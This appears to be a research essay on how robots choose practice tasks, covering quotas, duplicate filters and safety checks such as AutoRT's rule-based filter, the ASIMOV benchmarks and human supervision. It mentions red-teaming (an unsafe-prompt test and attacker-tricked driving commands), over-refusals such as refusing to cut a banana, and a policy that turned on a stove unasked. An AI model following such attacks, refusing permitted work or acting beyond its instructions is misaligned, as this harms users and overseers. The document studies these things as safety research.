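A quota limits the share of attempts that one kind of task can take, and its effect on the number of successes is easy to calculate. Suppose again that a robot's success rates are 0.9 for picking, 0.3 for opening drawers and 0.1 for wiping. It makes 100 attempts, which would take about 80 minutes at Tether's pace, and splits the attempts not used for picking evenly between drawers and wiping.

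| Limit on picking | Successful picks | Drawers opened | Successful wipes | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 attempts | 72 | 3 | 1 | 76 |
| 60 attempts | 54 | 6 | 2 | 62 |
| 40 attempts | 36 | 9 | 3 | 48 |
| 20 attempts | 18 | 12 | 4 | 34 |

Every 20 attempts shifted from picking to other tasks result in 18 fewer successful picks and only four more successes on the other tasks. A team that already has thousands of picks may think this a good trade. A team that judges its system by the number of successful episodes would see that number fall by more than a third when it lowered the cap from 80 to 40, and would be tempted to remove the cap.

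AutoRT's records allow a similar estimate for a quota by executor. At the recorded success rates, giving 1,000 of the scripted routine's episodes to RT-2 would have replaced about 210 successes with 47, though some of those 47 might have been openings and closings, which the script cannot do. Ahn and colleagues do not compare different odds of choosing each executor, but they tested their retrained versions of RT-1 on wiping. The version trained on all the data succeeded in three of ten attempts and the one trained on only the teleoperated data in two of ten, a difference too small to support a choice of quota.

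The kind of quota also affects what the robot learns:

- A quota by verb is easy to evade by accident, because a proposer that has used up "put" can write "transfer" or "relocate". The system has to group verbs by motion first.
- A quota by object leaves the motion alone. A robot limited to five attempts per object can still spend 100 attempts picking up 20 objects.
- A quota by executor is immune to rewording if the system chooses the executor before the proposer writes anything, as AutoRT does. But it is coarse, since teleoperation covers both wiping a table and moving a cup.

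A team can also apply quotas after collection, by deciding how often training draws on each task. This takes no robot time, but it can't supply motions the robot never recorded. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) tested equal shares in simulation. Its robot policy learned new tasks from expert demonstrations while rehearsing old ones from recordings of its own attempts. When training drew on every old task equally often, the policy scored 3 points lower on those tasks than when each task's share followed the length of its recordings. Equal shares gave extra weight to tasks with short recordings, which can slightly reduce performance, at least when the longer tasks need more practice.

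Some systems limit practice on a skill according to the success rate. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent in a simulated game moves on from a skill once its success rate reaches a threshold. Of the values tried between 0.5 and 0.9, 0.7 gave the best final performance. The paper suggests that with a lower threshold the agent moves on before it is reliable, while with a higher one it keeps perfecting basic skills. The agent trained for 10 billion steps, so it could measure its success rates far more accurately than a physical arm could.

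### Four ways to spot a repeat

Attempt counts and quotas work only if the system can recognize the same task in different words. Duplicate removal also depends on this, because it rejects proposals that are too close to earlier ones. The system can compare proposals by verb and object, overlap in wording, similarity in meaning or a language model's judgment. Each method sometimes matches tasks that require different actions from the robot and fails to match tasks that require the same ones.

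| Method | Keeps both, though they are the same | Rejects one, though they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same verb and object | "place the cup on the tray" and "set the cup on the tray" | "turn the cup upside down" and "turn the cup so its handle points left" |
| Word overlap, limit 0.7 | "put the sponge in the sink" and "drop the scrubber into the basin" (0.33) | "screw the lid onto the jar" and "drop the lid onto the jar" (0.83) |
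| Distance in meaning | "put the stapler in the tray" and "return the lemon to the fruit bowl" | "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" |
| Model's opinion (GenSim) | "put-block-in-bowl" and "color-sequenced-block-insertion" | "color-ordered-insertion" and "color-coordinated-insertion-rearrange" |

Matching verbs and objects is the simplest method, but it ignores the rest of the sentence and works only if there is a verb and an object to extract. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found such a pair in only 26,559 of 52,445 instructions that a language model had written for its own training. The others were mostly questions or more complicated sentences. Robot tasks are usually short commands, so the method should find a pair in most of them.

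*Self-Instruct* is also the source of the best-known limit on word overlap. The system started with 175 tasks written by people and asked GPT-3 for more, using a quota of six human-written and two model-written examples in each prompt. The system added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every earlier one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both instructions contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides twice the length of that series by the total number of words in the two instructions.

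Wang and Kordi's team give no results for other limits. They tested how much the extra instructions helped by having people rate the trained model's answers to 252 new requests. The gains nearly stopped after about 16,000 instructions, although more than 36,000 others had passed the filter. Having a stronger model rewrite the training answers improved the results by a further 10%. The gains may have leveled off because the filter let through many instructions that taught the same thing, but the experiment doesn't test this.

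*SeRL* (2025), a self-training method for language models, also uses a similarity limit of 0.7 and cites earlier work as the reason. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that this limit removes about half of the generated instructions, while a limit of 0.85 removes about 20%. It uses the looser limit, then groups the instructions into clusters and mixes clusters within each training batch, so that similar instructions are spread out instead of deleted.

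Neither limit suits robot tasks, because tasks for one table share most of their words. One SOAR scene has a blue plate, a carrot, a purple eggplant and a lemon, and its six tasks are to put each food on the plate and take it off again. Applied in list order, a limit of 0.7 keeps the two carrot tasks and rejects the other four, so the robot would practice with only one object. A limit of 0.85 also keeps the task of putting the eggplant on the plate. But it rejects the task of taking the eggplant off, because that sentence is too similar to the one about the carrot, so the eggplant would stay on the plate.

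Comparing tasks by distance in meaning handles synonyms better. The system compares sentences the way AutoRT did to measure variety in language, and it rejects a task that is too close to an earlier one. Sentences about the same drawer tend to be close together even when they describe opposite actions. Rejecting "close the drawer" would remove the task that lets the robot practice opening it again. Like AutoRT's measure, the method also treats the same motion with two different objects as two tasks.

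Comparing programs instead of sentences might avoid some of these errors. In GenSim, Wang and colleagues converted the code of each simulated task into numbers and found six clusters, including one made up mostly of rope tasks and one of building tasks. They consider these numbers more informative than the instructions, but used them to find related tasks to train on together, not to reject duplicates.

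### GenSim's three votes

GenSim uses GPT-4 rather than a similarity limit to decide which tasks enter its library. After a new task's code produces a successful demonstration, the system asks GPT-4 three times, in parallel, whether the task is interesting enough to add to the existing ones and whether the code does what the task description says. The task enters the library only if the answers agree.

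Requiring agreement makes the filter reject more good tasks as well as more bad ones. Suppose the model accepts a good task 90% of the time and a duplicate 50% of the time. If its answers were independent, requiring three acceptances would let through 73% of good tasks and 12.5% of duplicates. Answers from one model tend to share mistakes, so the real filter probably lets through more duplicates than that.

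Some duplicates got through. Wang and colleagues list three tasks with different names, and in some cases different code, that all amounted to putting colored objects into colored bowls, and another three that amounted to matching colored balls with bowls. One name, "ball-in-bowl-obstacle-course", suggests a new kind of challenge, but the goal was still to put balls into bowls. If attempts had been counted by task name, each of these tasks would have been counted as untried.

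The rejected task in the table above is harder to judge. The robot had to take L-shaped blocks out of their slots and insert them into other slots in a set color order. In one answer, GPT-4 called the difference from an existing insertion task minor. In another, it said that rearranging the blocks would take more complex manipulation, but rejected the task because its code did not enforce the order. The code deserved to be rejected, but rejecting the task also discarded the idea of removing a block before inserting it.

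The vote seems to have reduced repetition without removing it. Wang and colleagues say that the model favored tasks already common in the library, especially when the voting step was off. Color-matching and pick-and-place tasks were common, while tasks with ropes or piles of small objects were rarer. The paper doesn't give counts with and without the vote, so the size of the effect is unknown. The proposer's prompt may have added to the problem, since it included the claim that tasks with "more colors and shapes are interesting".

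Besides wasting attempts, duplicate tasks can give a policy conflicting training examples. Wang and colleagues point out that "put-block-in-bowl" and "place-red-in-green" have similar instructions but can send the same red block to different bowls.

### New objects on the table

All of these methods act on the list of tasks. AutoRT's team instead changed what the proposer saw, by scattering objects around the rooms and swapping them every day.

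Swapping objects has an advantage over a filter because it gives the proposer something new to write about instead of rejecting what it wrote. Whether the motion also changes depends on the objects. A jar with a screw lid or a bag with a zipper lends itself to a new motion, while a plastic toy or a soda can lends itself mostly to being picked up. In AutoRT's scripted picks, a new object changed the object named in the task but not the motion.

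Staff can also run out of new objects. If they put out ten a day from a collection of 100, objects would start repeating after ten working days, and each would appear about 15 times over seven months. These repeats may still be useful, since each object returns in a different place, next to different objects.

Ahn and colleagues don't compare days or rooms with and without the swaps, so it's unclear how much of the variety in their images came from the objects and how much from the range of buildings.

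SOAR offers indirect evidence that varied scenes help. Zhou and colleagues trained one policy on autonomous data from all ten scenes and compared it with policies trained on single scenes, using six tasks in three of the scenes. The pooled policy succeeded 65% of the time on average, against 58% for the single-scene policies. The gain was largest in a scene with only 200 successes, where success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 40% to 70%. In the scene with 2,056 successes, success on each of the two tasks fell by 10 percentage points. The pooled policy also had more data, so variety may not fully explain the gain. Still, the result suggests that data from other scenes can help a scene with few successes, which would make uneven counts between scenes less harmful than they look.

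Qin and colleagues contrast RATs, which changes the robot's next goal, with SimWorld Studio, which uses the agent's performance to change the simulated environment and the difficulty of its tasks. In a physical room, staff have to rearrange the surroundings, and they can also keep hazardous objects out.

### When the ordinary tasks run out

A table with a few objects supports a limited number of sensible tasks, and once these have been accepted, a strict duplicate filter passes only what is left. Suppose every batch of 20 proposals contains 19 ordinary tasks and one odd one, such as balancing a cup on a bottle. At the start, nothing is a repeat, so the filter passes all 20 and 5% of the accepted tasks are odd. After a few weeks, 18 of the 19 ordinary tasks in each batch might be repeats. The filter then passes one ordinary task and one odd one, so half of the tasks the robot attempts are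 odd, even though the proposer still suggests odd tasks at the same rate.

As Zhang and colleagues describe, RATs sends rejected tasks back to the proposer instead of having the robot attempt them. This saves the robot's time, but when the only remaining reason to reject a task is that it isn't new, RATs keeps asking until the proposer returns something unusual.

The evidence that demanding novelty produces odd tasks is indirect. GenSim's proposer wrote tasks to differ from those in its growing library, and some required motions that the simulated robot could not make, such as lifting a ball over a wall of boxes with a spatula or stacking bowls by size. Wang and colleagues describe these as motions that the model had failed to ground in what the robot could do, and they don't blame the demand for novelty. The bad tasks that AutoRT's filter missed are also consistent with this effect, since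 they all came from the prompt that demanded variety. Neither team varied how strictly it demanded novelty to see whether the share of odd tasks changed.

Replacing a ban on repeats with a score that falls with each attempt still favors odd tasks. With the usual novelty score, an ordinary task that the robot has tried once scores 0.71, while an untried odd task scores 1. Odd tasks therefore rank highest as long as the proposer keeps writing new ones. A quota can limit them by reserving a fixed share of attempts for tasks the robot has done before. Fresh objects also help, because an ordinary task with a new object scores 1, the same as an untried odd task.

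## Tests of written rules, automatic filters and human review

A score based on novelty and difficulty can rank a dangerous task first, and neither quotas nor duplicate removal accounts for danger. Teams that let a language model propose tasks therefore add safeguards such as written rules, a filter that applies them, people who can refuse a task, and physical limits on the arm. AutoRT used all of these, and Ahn and colleagues measured how well the rules and the filter worked.

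### What AutoRT's rules contain

The robot constitution has nine rules in four groups. Three foundational rules adapt the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Ahn and colleagues dropped the part of the first law that forbids a robot to do nothing while a person comes to harm, because their robots could do little and they didn't want to bias the robots toward inaction. They also put protecting the robot ahead of obeying orders, reasoning that for now people's requests could endanger the robots.

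Three safety rules exclude living things, sharp objects and electrical objects, and two embodiment rules cover weight and the robot's single arm. The last rule, for guidance, contains whatever aim the user sets.

Ahn and colleagues write that the safety rules discourage handling fragile objects, but none of the rules they print mentions such objects. A proposal to balance a glass on the table's edge would break none of them, since the glass is light, blunt and easy to hold in one hand.

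The worked examples in the filter's prompt also loosen the rules. Plants are living things and a coffee grinder is electrical, yet the examples assign "water the plants" and "put the beans into the coffee grinder" to a human operator. These exceptions are sensible, but they appear only in the examples, so the language model has to infer how far they extend.

The filter can also rewrite a task, so the robot may attempt something that the proposer never wrote. In one test, a version without the rules changed a proposal to pick up scissors and simulate cutting into "pick scissors and knock".

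### The filter in ordinary scenes

Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposals from 64 scenes by hand, counting a task as suitable only if it was both safe and feasible. Subtraction gives the number of suitable tasks that the filter rejected.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 200 | 14 | 214 |
| Filter rejected | 28 | 17 | 45 |
| All proposals | 228 | 31 | 259 |

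The filter raised the share of suitable tasks from 88% to 93%. It caught 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%), but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 38% to 71%. Most of the tasks it rejected were suitable. Ahn and colleagues prefer rejecting too many tasks to rejecting too few, which is reasonable when another proposal is very easy to generate.

The label "unsuitable" covers both dangerous and impossible tasks, so the test doesn't show how many of the 14 misses could have hurt someone or broken something.

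All 14 errors came from the teleoperation prompt, and Ahn and colleagues blame its demand for variety. But it is also the only prompt that leaves the kind of motion open, and a prompt that allows only "pick" and an object name gives the model few ways to write an unsuitable task. Ahn and colleagues don't report how many of the 259 proposals came from each prompt, so the prompts' error rates can't be compared.

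The 28 suitable tasks that AutoRT's filter wrongly rejected could have increased drift toward easy tasks if the filter rejected unusual tasks more often. Suppose 70 of every 100 suitable proposals are pick-and-place, and a filter wrongly rejects 5% of those but 28% of the others, because they look stranger. It would lose about 12% of suitable tasks, as AutoRT's filter did, and pick-and-place would rise from 70% to about 75% of the remaining tasks. Nobody has checked whether AutoRT's losses followed this pattern.

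The harm the 14 misses can do depends on how the system chooses among the tasks the filter accepts. AutoRT chooses at random, so about 6.5% of its choices would be unsuitable at this error rate. Suppose another system ranked ten accepted tasks by novelty and attempted the top one, and the unsuitable tasks tended to be the most novel. The chance that at least one of the ten is unsuitable is about 49%, so nearly half of the robot's attempts could go to unsuitable tasks.

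### Scenes with dangerous objects

For a harder test, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing people, lifelike toy animals and sharp objects. They compared three prompts for the proposer: one written to produce unsafe tasks, one without the rules, and one with them. They then screened the proposals with a filter that had the rules, a filter that didn't, or no filter. Each cell below gives the share of remaining tasks that were safe and feasible.

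| Proposer's prompt | No filter | Filter without rules | Filter with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to be unsafe | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| With rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Adding the rules to the proposer's prompt raised the share of safe tasks from 18% to 70% before any filtering. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the rules work best in both the prompt and the filter. The unsafe prompt with a rule-based filter had the highest percentage in the table, but it left only 13 usable tasks, compared with 25 when the rules were in both places.

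The number of bad tasks that got through changed much less. With the rules in the filter, six got through when the proposer had no rules and five when it had them. The filter caught 94% of the unsuitable tasks from the unsafe prompt, 85% of those from the prompt without rules, and 67% of those from the prompt with rules. (The paper prints that last fraction as 26 of 39, but the table's other counts give 10 of 15, which matches the percentage.)

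This is probably because a proposer given the rules already leaves out the obvious violations. The remaining violations are ones a language model can interpret the rules as allowing, and the filter is another language-model call with the same rules, so the two checks tend to miss the same tasks. However, the numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

One scene had scissors and a fire extinguisher on a table. The filter with the rules rejected nine of ten proposals, including cutting paper and moving the extinguisher to a cabinet. It accepted rotating the extinguisher to read its label, presumably because the weight rule only forbids lifting. The filter without the rules rejected only a proposal to lift the table. Its prompt still contained worked examples of rejections that cited the missing rules by number, so a few examples had little effect without the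 rules.

The experiment can't show how much of the danger came from the demand for variety, because no version removed that demand and changed nothing else. The prompts with and without the rules both include a request for creative, complex motions. The unsafe prompt drops that request, but it also describes a robot whose job is to disassemble an office and gives examples such as taking a hand and twisting it. The request for creative office tasks did no better than the request for damage, at 18% against 27%, but the difference could be chance, and scenes full of dangerous objects would probably produce many bad proposals under any open-ended prompt.

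### Generating rules from images and injury reports

AutoRT's team wrote its rules by hand, while Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used a model to write the rules in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The process started with ordinary images from robots and head-mounted cameras, and an image generator added something hazardous, such as a chainsaw or a small child. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with a rule against each bad one. A merging step combined thousands of these rules into shorter lists.

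To test the lists, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, which pairs situations with instructions. Some situations come from US hospital injury reports. For each pair, the model being tested answers whether the instruction violates its rules, and its score is how often it agrees with human judgments of whether the instruction is undesirable. The validation sets have 1,140 human labels.

The team ran the test in two modes. In the second, the prompt reversed the model's sense of good and bad but told it to follow its constitution strictly. Any agreement with people that survives the reversal should come mainly from the rules. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

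| Rules | Length in characters | Normal mode | Reversed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal mode, the rules add at most about five points, and part of that gain may come from the wording of the question. The model without rules was asked whether an instruction was desirable, which Sermanet and colleagues call more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a rule. Two lines of rules did slightly better than 128 long ones. The rules apparently add little that a capable, cooperative model hasn't already learned.

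The long lists are much more useful in reversed mode. Unlike a rule to act like a good person, a rule against leaving a fenced area doesn't depend on anyone's idea of goodness. But the longest list is about 300,000 characters, and a filter would have to read it before every decision. The 32-rule list is one twenty-fourth as long and scored within about two points of it, averaged across the two modes.

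"Amended" refers to an automatic process in which a language model invents a situation where a rule gives the wrong answer, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats. For one list of 32 rules, five rounds raised the average score from 68.7% to 80.6%. For the Three Laws, ten rounds lowered it from 75.1% to 67.7%.

On the injury questions, the Three Laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% without rules to 87.6%, but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. A list of six generated rules gave both models their best scores, 94.7% for Gemini and 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. This validation set has only 163 human labels, so Gemini's five-point gain over its score without rules amounts to about eight answers.

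Generated lists include rules that AutoRT's nine leave out. One list prohibits dropping objects from a height and putting fingers into small gaps. Another requires a tidy workspace, which would discourage the kind of clutter that AutoRT's supervisors created when they tried to raise a novelty score. It also requires the robot to ask for human guidance in unfamiliar situations. A robot that practices whatever is most novel would have to ask about most of its preferred tasks, and nobody may be available during an overnight run.

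Adding rules also increases mistaken refusals. In a live video demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana under a rule that protects fragile items. It also refused to cut an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call the first a lack of common sense and the second a moral question on which people disagree. Refusals like these would remove tasks that involve tools from a practice curriculum and leave those that involve moving light objects.

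Sermanet and colleagues say their lists are for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees. They also sketch a separate "safety brain" that would check every command from the robot's main model, but they didn't build it. In a small test that supports the idea, they took seven driving situations in which an attacker had tricked a model into issuing a dangerous command, and had a second model check the commands. Without any rules, the second model flagged five of the seven. It flagged all seven when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a reminder that the situation was real.

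### Rules that depend on seeing

AutoRT's filter reads only text, so it can reject a fire extinguisher by name but can't tell a full bottle from an empty one unless the scene description mentions it. A model that sees the image could in principle do better. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0.

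One part of the test pairs 164 images with statements of a robot's limits. In one example, the robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and can't lift anything heavier. The model has to point to the objects the robot may handle, and it fails if any point lands on a forbidden object. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models of September 2025 failed between 38.6% and 75% of the time. For two of the leading models, questions about the shape and type of the gripper caused the most failures or tied for the most.

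The leading models identified the likely injury from written descriptions of accidents 92.3% of the time on average. When the danger appeared in a video, accuracy was 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Judging how a proposed action would change the risk was also harder, and the top models were right 74% of the time. A proposal filter needs this last ability most, because it has to judge actions before they happen.

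Models improved when they reasoned longer before answering, and small, fast models gained most. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 examples that listed every object in the image and marked whether each one met the limit. Its failure rate fell below that of every major model they had tested, and its reasoning became half as long.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's July 2026 planning model for robots outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The same month, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. A good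 proposal filter would have to do all of this. Google DeepMind's official description of the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), nonetheless bars users from relying on it for safety-critical work.

### Harmless instructions, hazardous movements

The checks described so far apply to the instruction, but the robot may do something else. *OGAM* (2026) describes a test of OpenVLA, a learned policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, on 87 automatically generated instructions. A language model classified 24 as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous, and human reviewers who didn't see its labels agreed with it on 74. Most disagreements were about phrases such as "put X in Y" when Y isn't a container.

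OpenVLA completed none of the 24 feasible tasks. In 43 of the 87 attempts, it performed or visibly tried a task from its training instead. For example, when an instruction named the plate, the robot reached for the bowl, as in the training task of putting the bowl on the plate.

In thirteen attempts, the robot created hazards that nobody had requested. It tipped over a wine bottle three times during failed grasps, squeezed cream cheese between a plate and the stove, and dropped a bowl from a height. When told to put the rack in the stove, it turned the stove on and left it unattended. A filter that checks only the instruction would be unlikely to catch any of these hazards.

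This matters for systems that ask for varied wording, such as PlayWorld, because it is then harder to predict from a task's text what the arm will do. *OGAM*'s results suggest that asking for varied language can increase risk even if every sentence passes the filter.

The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) argues that a single action can change what is dangerous in a scene, so tests that use fixed text questions are of limited use for judging robots. One alternative is to monitor the robot while it moves. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SAFE, a method that predicts imminent failure from a robot policy's internal signals. Such a monitor could interrupt a bad grasp even when the instruction was sound.

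### People who refuse and people who watch

In AutoRT, people checked teleoperated tasks more closely than others. The person about to operate the robot read the task first and could refuse it, and operators refused all 14 tasks that the filter had wrongly let through. Only 4% of attempts were teleoperated. For the rest, a supervisor watched several robots at once and could stop them with a physical emergency button.

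If a team gave the open-ended teleoperation prompt to a capable autonomous policy, the robot would receive any tasks the filter had wrongly approved without anyone reading them first.

Ahn and colleagues had one person supervise three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. They did not test whether supervisors noticed fewer problems as the number of robots rose, and they don't report how often supervisors pressed the button or what they missed.

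A person supervising several robots can miss the moment to intervene. For the video part of ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues had five people watch clips of five to ten seconds and mark the last moment at which a robot could have stepped in to prevent an injury. The team kept only clips whose marks had a standard deviation under one second, so viewers of a single clip can agree closely on when to act. A supervisor who divides attention evenly among four robots sees each one for only 15 seconds of every minute and may be looking at the wrong robot when the last chance to step in passes. Teleoperating one of the four leaves even less time for the rest.

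Models can help with part of this job. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last safe moment was off by 0.75 seconds on average. Hansen and Xu report that the newer Gemini model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this ability as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

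Having people read tasks before the robot attempts them avoids the timing problem but takes labor. If each task took ten seconds to check, as in GenSim, and each arm started a new task every 48 seconds, as in Tether, one reviewer working without pause could keep up with fewer than five arms. Zhou and colleagues in effect did their review once, before the run, by writing the list of tasks themselves. When SOAR fell back on a random task, it therefore chose only from tasks that people had already approved. If a language model had written the tasks freely, the same fallback would have skipped the check.

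In AutoRT, staff also did some of the review before any tasks were proposed, by removing objects that a robot shouldn't handle. This works however a task is worded and however the policy carries it out. Removing the wine bottle would have prevented all three spills in *OGAM*'s test, but the robot would then never learn to handle bottles.

The selection rule also has to account for refusals. If the system counts only attempts, a task that a person refuses still has a count of zero, so it keeps the highest possible novelty score and can come up again in the next round. AutoRT's proposer has no memory of earlier tasks, so it could propose the same refused task twice for the same scene. Recording refused tasks as permanently excluded would solve both problems.

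### What remains when nobody is there

An unattended robot has no supervisor to stop it, so its safety depends more on physical limits. AutoRT's robots had force stops and a fixed driving area, though people were usually watching too. For PlayWorld's unattended runs, Yin and colleagues capped the motion of each joint to prevent sudden movements and set conservative limits on where the arm could reach.

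They write that this simple design works well in practice, and the long runs support that claim. But they didn't run the arm without the limits, so their results don't show how many accidents the limits prevented. They also used low-risk objects, including a towel, some blocks and a toy polar bear.

As a side effect, SOAR's plexiglass walls made the camera's view less familiar to the policy, because the robots' earlier training images contained no such barriers. Zhou and colleagues list this among the changes their system had to cope with.

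Each limit covers only some hazards. A force threshold might have stopped the robot in *OGAM*'s test from crushing the cream cheese, but tipping a bottle takes little force, and the bottle can fall inside the permitted area. Neither kind of limit deals with a stove left on. Simulated benchmarks can hide the consequences of such accidents because the simulator resets the scene after each attempt. *From bits to atoms* warns that these resets don't show whether a physical robot could recover.

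Physical limits also don't change the rule that selects tasks, and they can give it misleading data. Suppose a force stop interrupts half of the robot's attempts to wedge a book into a tight shelf, and the other half succeed. If the system records each stop as an ordinary failure, the success rate is 0.5 and the task gets the highest score for intermediate difficulty. The robot would then keep returning to a task that repeatedly triggers its safety stop. If the system logs the stops separately, it can drop the task after the first few.
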